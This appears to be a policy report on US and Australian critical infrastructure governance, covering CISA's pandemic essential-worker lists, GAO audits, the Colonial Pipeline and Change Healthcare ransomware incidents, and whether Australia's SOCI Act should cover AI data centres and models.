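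CISA published its first list of essential workers on 19 March. In *Memorandum on Identification of Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers During COVID-19 Response*, its director, Krebs (2020), said the agency had consulted other federal agencies, "industry experts", and state and local officials. Some entries were very specific, such as blood donors, suppliers of disinfectant to water plants, and workers in slaughterhouses. Krebs described the list as "overly inclusive" by design and asked for corrections. This was a sensible way to start, because leaving out one obscure supplier could have stopped a water plant, while a governor could ignore an entry that went too far.

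It is unclear how much of the first draft came from the sector councils. The Department of Homeland Security lists a COVID-19 call among council leaders on 11 March, eight days before CISA published its memorandum, and another on 20 March. CIPAC's *Cross-Sector Councils Leadership COVID-19 Call Agenda* (2020) lists the essential workforce as the first discussion topic for the second call. The "federal agency partners" that CISA consulted probably included the agencies that lead work with each sector. But neither the memorandum nor the agenda identifies who suggested which job.

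The councils' later role is clearer. Their leaders held calls every Friday until the end of June and then every other week, 23 in all by 2 October. They met under CIPAC, so they could give officials joint advice in private. The agenda for 3 April included states' quarantine rules for people crossing their borders, and the agenda for 19 June covered which essential workers should get priority for tests. CISA therefore had a regular way to find out where its guidance was causing trouble.

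### How the list grew

CISA published a much longer version of its guidance nine days after the first. It drew on "significant input" from other agencies, state and local governments, and industry groups, according to Leiter's *CISA Updates Guidance for Essential Critical Infrastructure Workforce* (2020). The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Response to COVID-19* (2020) pointed out that many of the new entries were for businesses that states had already added on their own, such as hardware stores and laundromats.

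| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 March 2020 | Fourteen categories of work, most of them based on the sectors |
| 2.0 | 28 March 2020 | New categories for commercial facilities, housing and hygiene; firearms businesses added |
| 3.0 | 17 April 2020 | More suppliers and maintenance workers; house movers and sellers of home-garden products added |
| 3.1 | 19 May 2020 | Small additions, such as workers who build electric vehicle charging stations |
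| 4.0 | 18 August 2020 | Education workers added; more emphasis on safety at work |

The early versions of CISA's guidance focused mainly on getting people to their workplaces. In Version 3.0, CISA recommended that states exempt essential workers from curfews and stay-at-home orders, according to *CISA's Critical Infrastructure Workforce Guidance* (Biser, 2020). The agency also clarified that suppliers to essential businesses counted as essential, but WilmerHale (2020) noted that the guidance still offered no solution for workers who had to cross state lines.

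By August 2020, most essential workers could get to work, and the greater problem was keeping them safe there. CISA's *Guidance on the Essential Critical Infrastructure Workforce* (2020) therefore asked employers to rank jobs by risk, considering how close together people worked, for how long, and whether they were indoors. CISA also added teachers and other school staff, whom it had previously left out because it assumed schools would be closed. In December 2020 the agency said it had no plans to revise the list again, but it published Version 4.1 in August 2021.

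### How advice became law

The list had no legal force of its own, so a company on it had no federal right to stay open. Krebs wrote that state and local governments were in charge of the response and that the list was not "a federal directive or standard".

Governors needed a definition of essential workers quickly, and CISA had one ready. California issued its stay-at-home order the day CISA published its first list, and the order let people in all sixteen critical infrastructure sectors continue to work. Belonging to a recognised sector therefore had a direct legal effect in the country's most populous state. AI companies would probably have benefited even without a sector of their own, because that list included data centre operators and software engineers under communications and information technology.

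Cleary Gottlieb counted 47 states, plus the District of Columbia, that ordered non-essential businesses to close. Of these, 31 states and the District incorporated CISA's list into their orders, often with additions. The other 16 states wrote their own lists, but few can have ignored CISA's entirely, because the lists overlapped heavily.

These numbers are approximate, because lawyers read some orders differently. *Essential Worker Exceptions From State Stay-At-Home Orders* (Madsen, Levasseur and Abbott, 2020) found that Kansas relied on the federal definition and that Delaware and Massachusetts did not cite it. Cleary Gottlieb classified all three the opposite way. Madsen and colleagues also counted only 44 states that had closed non-essential businesses by 28 April.

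Estimates of how many people the list covered also vary. In March 2020 the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, put the number at 62 million, or about 40% of American workers. In December CISA put it at about 90 million. The list had grown by then, and the two organisations may also have counted differently.

### One job in two states

Suppose two people worked as clerks in gun shops, one in Florida and one in New York.

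Florida's order of 1 April told residents to stay at home except for essential activities, but exempted workers on CISA's list and any later versions of it. CISA had added gun retailers to the list four days earlier, so gun shop clerks in Florida could go to work. A second order prevented cities and counties from imposing conflicting rules.

New York used its own definition of an essential business. The state closed gun shops but let liquor stores stay open (Natter, 2020, *What makes a business essential?*), so a gun shop clerk there had to stop working in the shop regardless of CISA's advice.

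Florida had already adopted CISA's future lists of essential workers, so CISA could change an enforceable state rule without any decision by Florida officials. When CISA added house movers on 17 April, Florida's exemption would have grown to include them. This saved time in an emergency, but it also gave companies a good reason to lobby CISA about lists that were officially only advice.

### Lobbying for a place on the list

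On 19 March, the day CISA published its list of essential workers, Doumit and Joseph (2020) sent a copy to the governor of Washington State on behalf of two forestry groups and asked that their industry be allowed to keep operating. The list included timber and paper workers under food and agriculture.

Other industries had to ask CISA for a place on its essential worker list. The first version left out coal companies, and their trade groups got them added. Natter reported that the battery maker Energizer and the National Chicken Council hired lobbyists. Laundrylux, a New York laundry company, also hired lobbyists, and CISA added laundromats. But several states already treated laundromats as essential, so CISA might have added them anyway. Lobbying did not always work. By mid-April, the alcohol industry still had no national designation as essential.

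The fiercest dispute was over firearms. Gun Owners of America's *CISA Guidance on the Essential Critical Infrastructure Workforce Should Be Amended* (2020) responded to CISA's public invitation to suggest changes. Everytown (2020), a gun-control group, objected that previous administrations had not treated the gun industry as essential, and it accused gun companies of exploiting the crisis. CISA added gun makers, retailers and shooting ranges in Version 2.0 of its guidance.

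In a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2020), Bennie Thompson, then the committee's chairman, asked CISA to explain why each category was on its list of essential workers and to name everyone who had contacted the agency about that category. Thompson also worried that employers could use the list to make people work in dangerous conditions. The list allowed businesses to stay open but did not give their employees the right to refuse to come in.

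CISA could not have written a usable list of essential workers in three days without help from industry, because officials in Washington would not have known every supplier that a water plant or a hospital depends on. But a company would make much the same case for being included whether the public needed it or it only wanted to keep trading. The councils represented owners, operators and trade associations, so the people who would have to do the work had much less say.

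CISA could have published each request with its reasons for accepting or rejecting it. That would have taken some staff time but would not have delayed the first list. The same safeguard would help if officials ever asked a council of AI developers which models had to stay available in an emergency, since each developer would have a commercial reason to name its own.

### Did essential services keep running?

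CISCC, an industry coalition, reviewed the pandemic's first year in *Guarding Against the Next National Supply Chain Crisis* (2021) and concluded that supply chains had "predominantly passed the test". Food and other essential goods kept reaching people, which CISCC credited to workers, governors and CISA.

The coalition had campaigned for states to adopt CISA's list, so its assessment was not neutral. The list's effect is also hard to separate from other measures that helped. Companies took their own precautions, such as utilities isolating control-room staff, and states with their own lists also exempted most of the same industries.

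CISCC was more critical of the differences between states. Companies had to follow hundreds of federal, state and local policies, which often changed. At one point New Mexico closed essential businesses for 14 days if they had four positive rapid tests within two weeks. States also had different rules on how workers should prove they were essential, so some companies created their own credentials. Companies could raise such problems on the council leaders' calls, but CISA had no power to make the states agree.

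CISA's list could help exempt food plants from closure orders, but several important ones still had to stop work because they could not get enough protective equipment.

### Infections in meatpacking plants

Slaughterhouse and meatpacking workers were on the list from the first day. They often stood close together indoors for long shifts, and the virus spread quickly among them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted 16,233 infections and 86 deaths among workers at 239 meat and poultry plants in April and May 2020. Several large plants closed temporarily.

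On 28 April, Trump signed an executive order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private production to meet national needs. He declared meat and poultry critical and told the Secretary of Agriculture to take appropriate action to keep processors operating, in line with federal health guidance. The order gave the Secretary the power to act and did not directly require any particular plant to open, although many people understood it as an order for plants to stay open. It still helped companies resist state and local health officials who wanted them to close.

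The meat industry had helped to shape the order. In 2022, a House subcommittee investigating the pandemic response reported that lawyers at Tyson Foods, one of the largest meat companies, had drafted a proposed version. The subcommittee had earlier found that at least 59,000 workers at the five largest meat companies caught the virus in the pandemic's first year, and that 269 died.

CISA's list did not cause all of these infections. Some workers would have caught the virus elsewhere, and the outbreaks began before Trump's order. Even without the list, governors would have been very reluctant to close the meat industry. Krebs had advised employers from the start to stagger shifts and keep workers apart where possible. In May, he added in *Advisory Memorandum on Identification of Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers During COVID-19 Response* (Krebs, 2020) that employers must comply with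 federal workplace safety requirements.

Still, the government did much more to keep the plants open than to make them safe. It used an emergency production law to keep them running but relied largely on guidance to protect workers. Companies had asked for permission to operate, and they received it before their workers had adequate protection.

Meatpacking was an extreme case, but CISA's *Strategies to Protect Our Critical Infrastructure Workforce* (2021) acknowledged "disproportionate illness and death in multiple sectors". Many of the essential workers affected had low-paid jobs that they could not do from home, according to the research review *COVID-19 and Essential Workers*.

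### Using the list to ration vaccines

The CDC used CISA's list to build its framework for deciding who should get the first vaccines, which arrived in December 2020. CISA gave the CDC the occupation codes and data sources behind the list, and the CDC later built its own coding system for essential workers on the same categories, as CDC's *About the Essential Worker Code Set* explains.

In March, including too many jobs on the list had seemed safer than including too few, because adding a job did not disadvantage other workers. But there were far too few vaccine doses for 90 million people. About 21 million healthcare workers came first. CISA suggested that states could then separate "frontline" workers, who dealt with the public and could not work from home, from the rest. States therefore had to choose among the industries that CISA had readily added in the spring.

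## How well does the model work outside its strongest sectors?

Officials hold up electricity and finance as models, so the records of those two sectors are a poor guide to how an ordinary sector performs. The best evidence on the rest comes from GAO, Congress's auditor, which has reviewed the sector programs for more than twenty years. It has found that most of the agencies leading the sectors cannot tell whether their efforts make companies safer. In two large failures, at a fuel pipeline in 2021 and a health payments company in 2024, sector bodies could pass on warnings but could not make either company take a basic precaution.

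### What the auditors found

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (February 2023) is the broadest of three recent audits with the same main title. The table distinguishes them by date and subject.

| Audit | Who GAO reviewed | Recommendations | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier audits, 2013 to 2022 | Various agencies | 88 | 58 in December 2022 |
| February 2023, duties of lead agencies | Nine agencies, covering all sixteen sectors | 1 | 1 |
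| September 2023, sharing of threat information | Fourteen agencies | 2 | 2, one of them partly addressed |
| January 2024, ransomware | Six lead agencies in four sectors | 11 | 9 in mid-2026, five of them partly addressed |

In the February 2023 audit, officials for 11 sectors said voluntary participation made their work harder, for instance because they struggled to collect information from companies. Officials for 13 sectors planned to ask for more staff or money. Only the EPA, which leads the water sector, tracked whether its own efforts were effective.

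Many agencies were also waiting for others to act first. CISA would not update the national plan, which dated from 2013, until the White House reviewed PPD-21, the directive then in force. The Treasury was waiting for the updated national plan before revising the plan for finance. The plan for schools, a subsector of government facilities, dated from 2010.

GAO's one new recommendation was that CISA set a timetable for helping the lead agencies. GAO reports that CISA now expects to set one by the end of March 2027, four years after the audit. The Treasury and the EPA finished new plans in 2025. But according to GAO, the pause in carrying out NSM-22 has since held up new sector risk assessments, which were still on hold in July 2026.

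The September audit, also titled *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), covered CISA, the FBI and 12 other agencies that lead sectors, which together had 11 ways of sharing cyber threat information. Thirteen of the 14 had begun to address obstacles that agencies and companies complained about, such as secrecy and delay, but none had fully solved them. One outside organisation said the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat was identified. Staff at an ISAC told GAO that CISA's automated feed of threat indicators was not tailored enough to be useful.

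GAO asked CISA to work out which of the 11 methods to keep. In 2025 CISA sent evidence of its monthly classified briefings and other improvements, but it had not compared them with the existing methods.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) examined ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The FBI had counted 870 victims among critical infrastructure organisations in 2022, in 14 of the 16 sectors. GAO found that none of the lead agencies for manufacturing, energy, healthcare and transport knew how many companies had adopted the recommended defences. The Department of Transportation objected that it could not verify information companies volunteered. GAO replied that even limited information would help the department decide where to direct support.

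These audits cannot be used to rank the sectors, because GAO mostly checked whether agencies measure risks and results, and an agency can do that badly while its sector responds well to emergencies. For example, the Energy Department has carried out neither of the two ransomware recommendations it received, although electricity has one of the best councils. The audits do show that the government has run this partnership since 1998 without finding out how well most of it works.

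CISA's outside advisers came closer to comparing sectors. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Building Resilience and Reducing Systemic Risk to Critical Infrastructure* (2022) found "variation in the collective capability of each sector" to support national work on risk. It also found that companies saw the government coordinating councils as their main route to officials on national security, but that the councils were "often uncoordinated" or lacked people who could take a problem to an agency's leaders. The committee wanted CISA to bring the weaker councils and ISACs closer to the standard of the stronger ones.

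The finding is believable, but the committee gave no scores and did not name the weak sectors. It based its report on workshops, and of the ten experts it thanked, six worked for financial or electricity companies and none for a water utility. The Congressional Research Service similarly reported in 2026 that some partnerships had drawn little interest while others had helped create "vibrant communities".

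### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

On 7 May 2021, the Colonial Pipeline Company found ransomware on its computers and shut down its pipeline, the main route for petrol to the East Coast. The shutdown stopped deliveries of more than 100 million gallons of fuel a day for nearly a week and led to price rises, panic buying and regional shortages, according to S&P Global's *Pipeline operators must start reporting cyberattacks to government* (2021).

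Before it was hacked, Colonial took part in the oil and gas industry's ISAC and in an Energy Department programme for sharing threat data, and it used their alerts, according to E&E News' *Colonial touts cyber 'best practices.' It was still hacked*. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, told senators that the hackers had entered through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. An ISAC can warn its members about weak accounts in general, but it cannot inspect a member's network or order the member to close an account.

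One of the first calls Colonial Pipeline's CEO, Blount, made was to the FBI, which arranged a call with CISA for later that day (MeriTalk's *Colonial Pipeline CEO Credits Collaboration for DoJ Retrieval of Part of Ransom*). The White House then brought together nine departments and agencies. *The Biden-Harris Administration Has Launched an All-of-Government Effort to Address Colonial Pipeline* (2021) lists their work. The EPA let several states sell fuel that did not meet the usual standards, the Transportation Department relaxed limits on driving hours for fuel lorries in 18 states and the District of Columbia, and the FBI sent other companies technical signs of the attack.

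These waivers were similar to the ones electricity executives had obtained after Hurricane Sandy. Neither the oil and gas council nor the ISAC appears on the White House's list. They may have helped informally, but the agencies already had the power to grant the waivers and were dealing directly with the one company that mattered.

Colonial announced on 13 May that it had restarted the whole pipeline, according to the Department of Energy's *Colonial Pipeline Cyber Incident*. It had paid a $4.4 million ransom on 8 May, and the FBI recovered about $2.3 million of it, CBS News (2021) reported. Those figures exclude the cost of the shortages to drivers and businesses.

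Before the attack, pipelines had only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines. Glick and Clements pointed out in *Statement FERC Chairman Richard Glick* that the electricity grid had mandatory standards, while nearly three million miles of pipeline had no comparable requirements. Both were members of the commission that oversees the grid's standards.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued its first directive twenty days after the shutdown. It required pipeline companies to report cyberattacks, find the gaps in their defences and plan how to close them. A second directive, on 19 July 2021, required specific protective measures, and TSA has renewed both since. Companies complained that the directives were too burdensome. CyberScoop's *TSA extends cyber requirements for pipeline owners* reported that the agency was moving towards requiring results and letting companies choose how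 to achieve them, in plans that TSA had to approve.

In November 2024, TSA (2024) proposed a permanent rule for higher-risk pipelines and railways. The temporary directives still applied in January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*.

### Change Healthcare, February 2024

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurance group UnitedHealth, carries claims and payments between insurers, hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. On 21 February 2024, hackers locked its systems with ransomware, and UnitedHealth disconnected them to stop the attack spreading. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and many hospitals and clinics could not bill for their work.

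The weakness was almost the same as Colonial's. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress that the hackers had used a stolen password on a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They were inside for nine days before launching the ransomware.

GAO had found in its ransomware audit, published three weeks earlier, that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the sector's lead agency, did not know how widely health organisations used the recommended defences. In 2021 GAO had also made seven recommendations on how HHS coordinated cybersecurity within the department and with the industry. HHS had still not fully carried out six of them at the end of 2022.

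The sector's bodies could help other organisations protect themselves. The health industry's ISAC circulated technical advice, and the American Hospital Association urged hospitals to consider cutting their connections to the affected company. This advice was sensible, but a hospital that followed it still could not send its claims. Neither the council nor the ISAC had a substitute for Change, or money to lend to a clinic that could not pay its staff.

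UnitedHealth advanced about $9 billion to healthcare providers, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, advanced more than $3 billion. On 12 March, officials called UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, and industry groups to the White House to press for faster help. As with Colonial Pipeline, the government dealt directly with the company once the crisis became serious.

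Most pharmacy services returned within a few weeks, but Change did not fully restore its claims clearinghouse until November, about nine months after the attack. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and estimated that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024. The hackers took data on roughly 190 million people. In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care.

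Health companies already had to follow a federal security rule, but it gave them considerable freedom to decide which safeguards were reasonable. In January 2025, HHS proposed a stricter version that would require a second proof of identity, encryption, and plans to restore important systems within 72 hours.

HHS also began analysing health organisations' answers to a self-assessment tool, and GAO closed one of its ransomware recommendations as a result. HHS reported that use of the defences generally rose between 2024 and 2025. However, the figures are self-reported by organisations that used the tool, so they may miss those with the weakest security.

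### Why water is so hard to organise

The United States has more than 153,000 drinking water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems. In testimony to a House subcommittee in May, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), GAO director Hinchman said that many had not taken basic precautions such as changing default passwords. They have too few skilled staff, and their older control equipment often does not work with modern security software. A utility with a limited budget may also have to meet legal standards for clean water before it spends on cybersecurity.

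In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran broke into a Pennsylvania water system, and workers had to stop pumping at one station and run the system by hand. In April 2026, the EPA, CISA and other agencies warned that Iran-linked groups were targeting equipment that water utilities commonly use.

WaterISAC can send a warning to a small utility, but the utility may have nobody who can act on it. An organisation from another sector told GAO that operators there often had only 10 to 15 employees and few or no cybersecurity staff. This also limited what they could report to the government.

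The EPA tried to impose a minimum standard in March 2023 by telling states to include cybersecurity in their existing inspections of public water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, arguing that the EPA had exceeded its authority and skipped the usual process for making a rule. Two national water associations joined them. A federal appeals court put the policy on hold in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, before there was a final ruling on whether it was legal.

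Both associations have seats on the water sector's coordinating council. Working within the partnership had not led them to accept the EPA's approach, although they did not oppose all regulation. One of them, the American Water Works Association, has since supported a bill to create an industry-run body, like NERC in the electricity sector, that would write binding standards under the EPA's supervision.

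The EPA has been more diligent than many lead agencies. After GAO criticised it in 2024, it completed a risk assessment and a plan for the water sector in January 2025. It also reviewed its powers and found that wastewater systems and small drinking water systems had no duty to assess their cyber risks, and that existing water laws gave it little authority to impose one. The plan therefore still depends on utilities acting voluntarily.

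Federal help may also shrink. Hinchman said the Department of Homeland Security's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut CISA's stakeholder engagement work by about 65% from the 2026 level, on top of the staff the agency has already lost.

### What separates strong sectors from weak ones

The evidence suggests that having a few large firms makes a sector's council easier to run, but it doesn't show that this makes companies more secure. Electricity and finance both have thousands of smaller firms, and large companies and trade associations do much of the work for them. The pipeline sector also has large companies, but that did not protect Colonial Pipeline. Concentration can even make a failure worse, as it did at Change Healthcare, because so many hospitals depended on it.

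The case for involving chief executives comes mainly from the electricity sector, where much of the praise is from participants. Blount reached the FBI on the first day without needing a council of chief executives. No audit has compared sectors by how much time their executives give, so executive involvement is the least tested of the four factors.

There is much better evidence that a lack of money holds a sector back. GAO has documented this in the water sector, and it also affects ISACs, the sectors' warning networks. Visner (2026), speaking for the Space ISAC, told a House subcommittee that ISACs get their funding mainly from members, so a poor industry will struggle to pay for a good one. But money does not guarantee good security. UnitedHealth, one of the country's largest companies, had protected an important portal with only a password.

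The evidence most strongly supports using a regulator with enforcement power to secure basic precautions. Electricity and finance both have one. Pipelines got binding rules only after voluntary guidelines had failed, and the EPA could not sustain its policy without clear authority. The details of the rules matter too, since Change Healthcare was already covered by a security rule when hackers broke in. It is unclear how much safer pipelines have become since 2021, because the Energy and Transportation departments still have not determined how widely their sectors use the recommended ransomware defences.

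Regulation also has drawbacks. CISA's advisory committee warned that companies already under federal regulation could face duplicate or conflicting demands, and it wanted CISA to leave those companies to their existing regulators.

These factors are hard to separate with so few cases. Electricity and finance have most of them, and water has very few. Frontier AI developers also have most of them but lack a regulator with power. In that respect they resemble pipeline companies before 2021, which were capable and had an active ISAC but no binding security standards.

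### Senator Warner's bill on sector plans

On 10 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act of 2026*. According to his office's *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (2026), some sectors had not updated their plans for more than a decade, and advances such as Anthropic's Mythos model had made up-to-date plans more urgent.

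The bill would give CISA one year to update the plans for all sixteen sectors, working with the agencies that lead those sectors. CISA would then have to reassess and reissue every plan at least every two years, and send copies to the relevant committees of Congress within 30 days of finishing each round. NSM-22 already requires a two-year cycle, but a President can pause a directive much more easily than an act of Congress.

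Each plan would have to address AI-assisted hacking, fake images and audio, and sabotage of the AI systems that infrastructure companies rely on, including tampering with those systems' training data. A plan for hospitals or banks could therefore cover an attack on an AI model they use. The bill would not create a sector for the companies that build those models, and its list of threats does not specifically include harm that a model causes without an attacker.

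Regular deadlines would address one of GAO's oldest complaints, and Congress could see which plans were late or lacked detail. But the bill provides no new money and gives the lead agencies no new power over companies. A small water utility would have a more recent plan but no additional staff to carry it out. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

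## How does Australia compel companies when cooperation fails?

The *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* gives the Australian government a single set of powers over eleven sectors, from energy and banking to data storage. During a serious incident, the Minister for Home Affairs can authorize officials to demand information from a company, order it to act, or send government cyber experts into its systems. In the US, sector councils cannot give orders, and the government's emergency powers vary by industry.

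The Act began as a way to find out who owned and controlled important assets. The *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* added the emergency powers, known as Part 3A, which at first applied only to serious cyber incidents. In 2024 Parliament widened two of the three powers to cover any kind of incident, such as a flood or sabotage.

Australia still relies on cooperation for most purposes. It has a voluntary partnership, the Trusted Information Sharing Network. CISC, the infrastructure security centre in the Department of Home Affairs, tells companies they can always ask the government for help. The government's two strongest powers are for companies that cannot or will not deal with a serious incident themselves.

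### Information, orders and intervention

The Minister can use Part 3A only if an incident has happened, is happening or is about to happen, and only if it meets three further conditions:

- It affects a critical infrastructure asset, for example by making it unavailable or unreliable, or by exposing confidential information about it.
- There is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security.
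- No other federal, state or territory regulatory system offers a practical and effective response.

If the incident relates to a declared national emergency, the Minister does not have to show the risk of serious harm separately, but the other conditions still apply.

The Secretary of Home Affairs, the department's most senior official, applies for permission, and the Minister must decide personally. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days. The Minister can issue a new one when it expires, but must consider how many there have already been.

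| | Information-gathering direction | Action direction | Intervention request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The company must give the Secretary information | The company must do something or stop doing it | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) acts on the company's systems |
| Incidents covered | Any kind | Any kind | Cyber incidents only |
| Who must agree | The Minister | The Minister | The Minister, the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister |
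| Consultation, unless the delay would defeat the purpose | The Secretary consults the company | The company gets a draft and 24 hours to comment | The company gets a draft and 24 hours to comment |
| If the company refuses | A civil penalty of up to 150 penalty units | Up to two years in prison, 120 penalty units, or both | ASD can act without the company's consent |

The Minister gives general approval for information-gathering, and the Secretary then chooses the questions. Each demand must be proportionate and technically feasible. A company cannot refuse to answer on the grounds that it might incriminate itself, but in most cases the Act bars prosecutors and anyone suing the company from using the answer as evidence.

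For an action direction, the Minister must approve the exact order, and the Secretary cannot change it. An order is allowed only if the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps, so a company that is handling the incident well should not receive one. The order must be necessary, proportionate and feasible, and the Minister must weigh its effect on the company's business. If the order requires a company to give personal information to another organisation, the minister responsible for privacy law must also agree.

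A company that follows an action direction in good faith does not have to pay damages for what it did, and neither do its staff, related companies or contractors. This protection goes further than the 2015 US information-sharing law, which may not cover defensive measures.

The fines are small for a large company. At the A$330 rate set in November 2024, 150 penalty units came to A$49,500, although courts can generally fine a company up to five times the stated maximum. The two-year prison sentence applies only if prosecutors charge an individual. A company that took all reasonable steps to comply has not committed an offence.

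The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, can intervene only after the Minister concludes that ordering the company to act would not work. The government does not have to try such an order, called an action direction, if it is clear that it would fail. ASD can then analyse computers, install software for that analysis, alter or delete data and programs, and disconnect or remove machines. It cannot attack the hackers' own systems or use force against anyone.

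Official summaries do not always distinguish clearly between cyber and other incidents. *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026) describes the framework as open to all types of incident, which is true of the two kinds of direction but not of intervention by ASD. A flow diagram from the Department of Home Affairs describes all three powers in terms of cyber incidents, which reflects the law before 2024.

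### An attack on a data centre

Suppose hackers use ransomware to lock part of Wattle, a data centre in Melbourne that mainly serves hospitals and the state government. Several hospitals lose access to patient records.

Because the attack is disrupting an essential service, Wattle must report it to ASD within 12 hours. It would have 72 hours for a less serious incident. Wattle also asks for help, and ASD's experts start advising its engineers. At this stage the Minister has no reason to order Wattle to do anything.

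On the second day, Wattle's lawyers advise it not to tell ASD which customers' backups the hackers have reached. The Secretary asks the Minister to authorise information-gathering, then demands that Wattle provide a list of those customers by evening. The list shows the hackers are moving towards more hospital systems.

The government wants Wattle to disconnect the affected servers. Wattle refuses because this would also cut off customers whose systems still work. The Minister sends Wattle a draft order and invites comments within 24 hours, but could skip this step if the hackers would reach the hospitals before then. If the Minister authorises the order, the Secretary issues it exactly as authorised. Wattle disconnects the servers, and the customers it cuts off cannot win damages from Wattle for obeying the order in good faith.

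The hackers still control the software that manages the remaining servers. Wattle's engineers cannot remove them, so another order to the company would be useless. The Prime Minister and Defence Minister agree by phone to an intervention, and each must make a written record within 48 hours. ASD then deletes the malicious software and takes away a computer to examine it. The permission ends as soon as the government no longer needs it to respond to the attack. It lasts at most 20 days, though the Minister can issue a new one.

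If a flood had damaged Wattle, the Minister could still have ordered it to give information or move the hospitals' data to another site. But Part 3A would not have allowed ASD to take over the work.

### Has the government used these powers?

CISC says that the Minister must give Parliament an annual report with statistics on the use of the powers. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who oversees Australia's intelligence agencies, checks what ASD does during an intervention. After any use of Part 3A, the Secretary must send a written report on the incident to Parliament's intelligence committee, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers.

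It is unclear whether the government has ever used the powers. Slay's February 2026 account of them gives no example. For now, the case for them rests mainly on how Parliament designed them and on the idea that companies cooperate sooner when they know an order could follow. That idea is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure because the government issues no order when a company cooperates early.

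Slay's review drew on 50 written submissions, 89 survey responses and discussions with more than 600 participants. People told Slay the Act had made company boards more aware of weaknesses in their infrastructure and had improved incident reporting. They also found the Act confusing and thought the government enforced it too weakly. Slay recommended real penalties for poor risk management, less duplication with other laws, and a study of whether the government should be able to intervene earlier. The government accepted all six recommendations in principle.

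The review has little direct evidence that the Act prevents harm. It cites a 2025 survey by SANS, an international training company, of 330 industrial security professionals. Regulated sites in that survey had as many incidents as others but 50% fewer financial losses and safety effects. This suggests that regulation helps companies limit damage. However, regulated companies may also be larger and better funded, and the survey did not test Australia's emergency powers.

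### Technology companies' objections

Technology companies object that government experts could damage systems they do not understand. A cloud provider may serve thousands of customers whose systems depend on one another in ways that only the provider's engineers know. Someone who disconnects the wrong server could turn a small outage into a large one.

The Act's safeguards partly address this. ASD can step in only after the Minister has considered the likely consequences and concluded that the company cannot or will not fix the problem. The company can normally point out errors in the plan, but the Minister can skip consultation when time is short, which is when outsiders are most likely to make a mistake. Even in an urgent case, a short call with the company's engineers before ASD changes anything would be worth the delay.

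Companies also object that courts have too little power to review these decisions. Lander & Rogers notes that Part 3A decisions are exempt from the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977. That law gives people a relatively simple way to challenge federal decisions. The constitution guarantees that a company can still ask the High Court to rule that the Minister had exceeded the powers in Part 3A. This route is narrower and more expensive, and the 20-day authorisation might expire before the case ended.

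The Act relies instead on senior ministers, the Inspector-General and Parliament. They can expose misuse of the powers, but mostly after it happens. There is good reason not to let a lawsuit delay an urgent response to an attack on hospitals. That reason is much weaker once the emergency is over, because a full review by a court could no longer delay the response.

### Does the Act cover AI?

The Act does not mention AI. A bank or hospital that runs an AI model on its own computers may already have to protect it, because data systems can count as part of the larger asset. The Australian Parliament's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (2024) made this explicit for systems that hold "business critical data". The term includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and information needed to run a critical asset.

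The Act is much less certain to cover a separate company that trains models or sells access to them. It defines its data storage or processing sector broadly enough to include almost any commercial data processing by computer, so a company selling access to an AI model probably belongs to that sector. But most of the Act's everyday duties apply only to a narrower group of critical assets within the sector.

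Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on policy, including AI safety, explains the gap in *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure*, its December 2025 submission to Slay's review. The submission says a data centre normally counts as critical only if it "wholly or primarily" serves governments or other critical infrastructure and that work involves business critical data. A data centre that serves the general public may fail the first test even if many hospitals and banks depend on its models. One that trains models may fail the second, because a model's weights might not count as business critical data.

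Good Ancestors' main example is a 550-megawatt AI campus that OpenAI and the data centre company NEXTDC plan to build in Sydney for A$7 billion. NEXTDC's chief executive has called it "nation-building digital infrastructure". The charity thinks the Act would probably not cover the campus, so the companies would not have to report cyberattacks or keep a risk management programme.

Good Ancestors is probably right about those everyday duties, but it seems to overstate the gap in the emergency powers. In its example, saboteurs disable a data centre that runs a popular AI model, and hospitals' diagnostic tools and banks' fraud checks fail as a result. It argues that the government could not give the data centre an action direction. But Part 3A also covers "critical infrastructure sector assets", which include assets the Act does not treat as critical in themselves. If the failure seriously affected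 a critical hospital or bank, the Minister could probably direct the data centre as well, if the other conditions were met.

Without these duties, an emergency would still be harder to manage. A data centre that does not have to report incidents might not tell the government about an attack until the hospitals had lost their systems. Officials might also know little about who owned the site or which customers used it.

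Good Ancestors wants the Act to cover data centres that train or run widely used AI models, regardless of who their customers are. It would later extend the Act to the models themselves and place duties on their developers, because a data centre's operator cannot see or fix most of a model's faults.

### The case for and against extending it

Slay found that the Act did not explicitly address AI risks and reported broad support for adding AI services to it. Nicholls's *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review* called AI services one of the law's critical gaps. But the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD, 2025) saw no strong case for expanding the Act at this stage, since companies were still adjusting to repeated changes and new layers of compliance.

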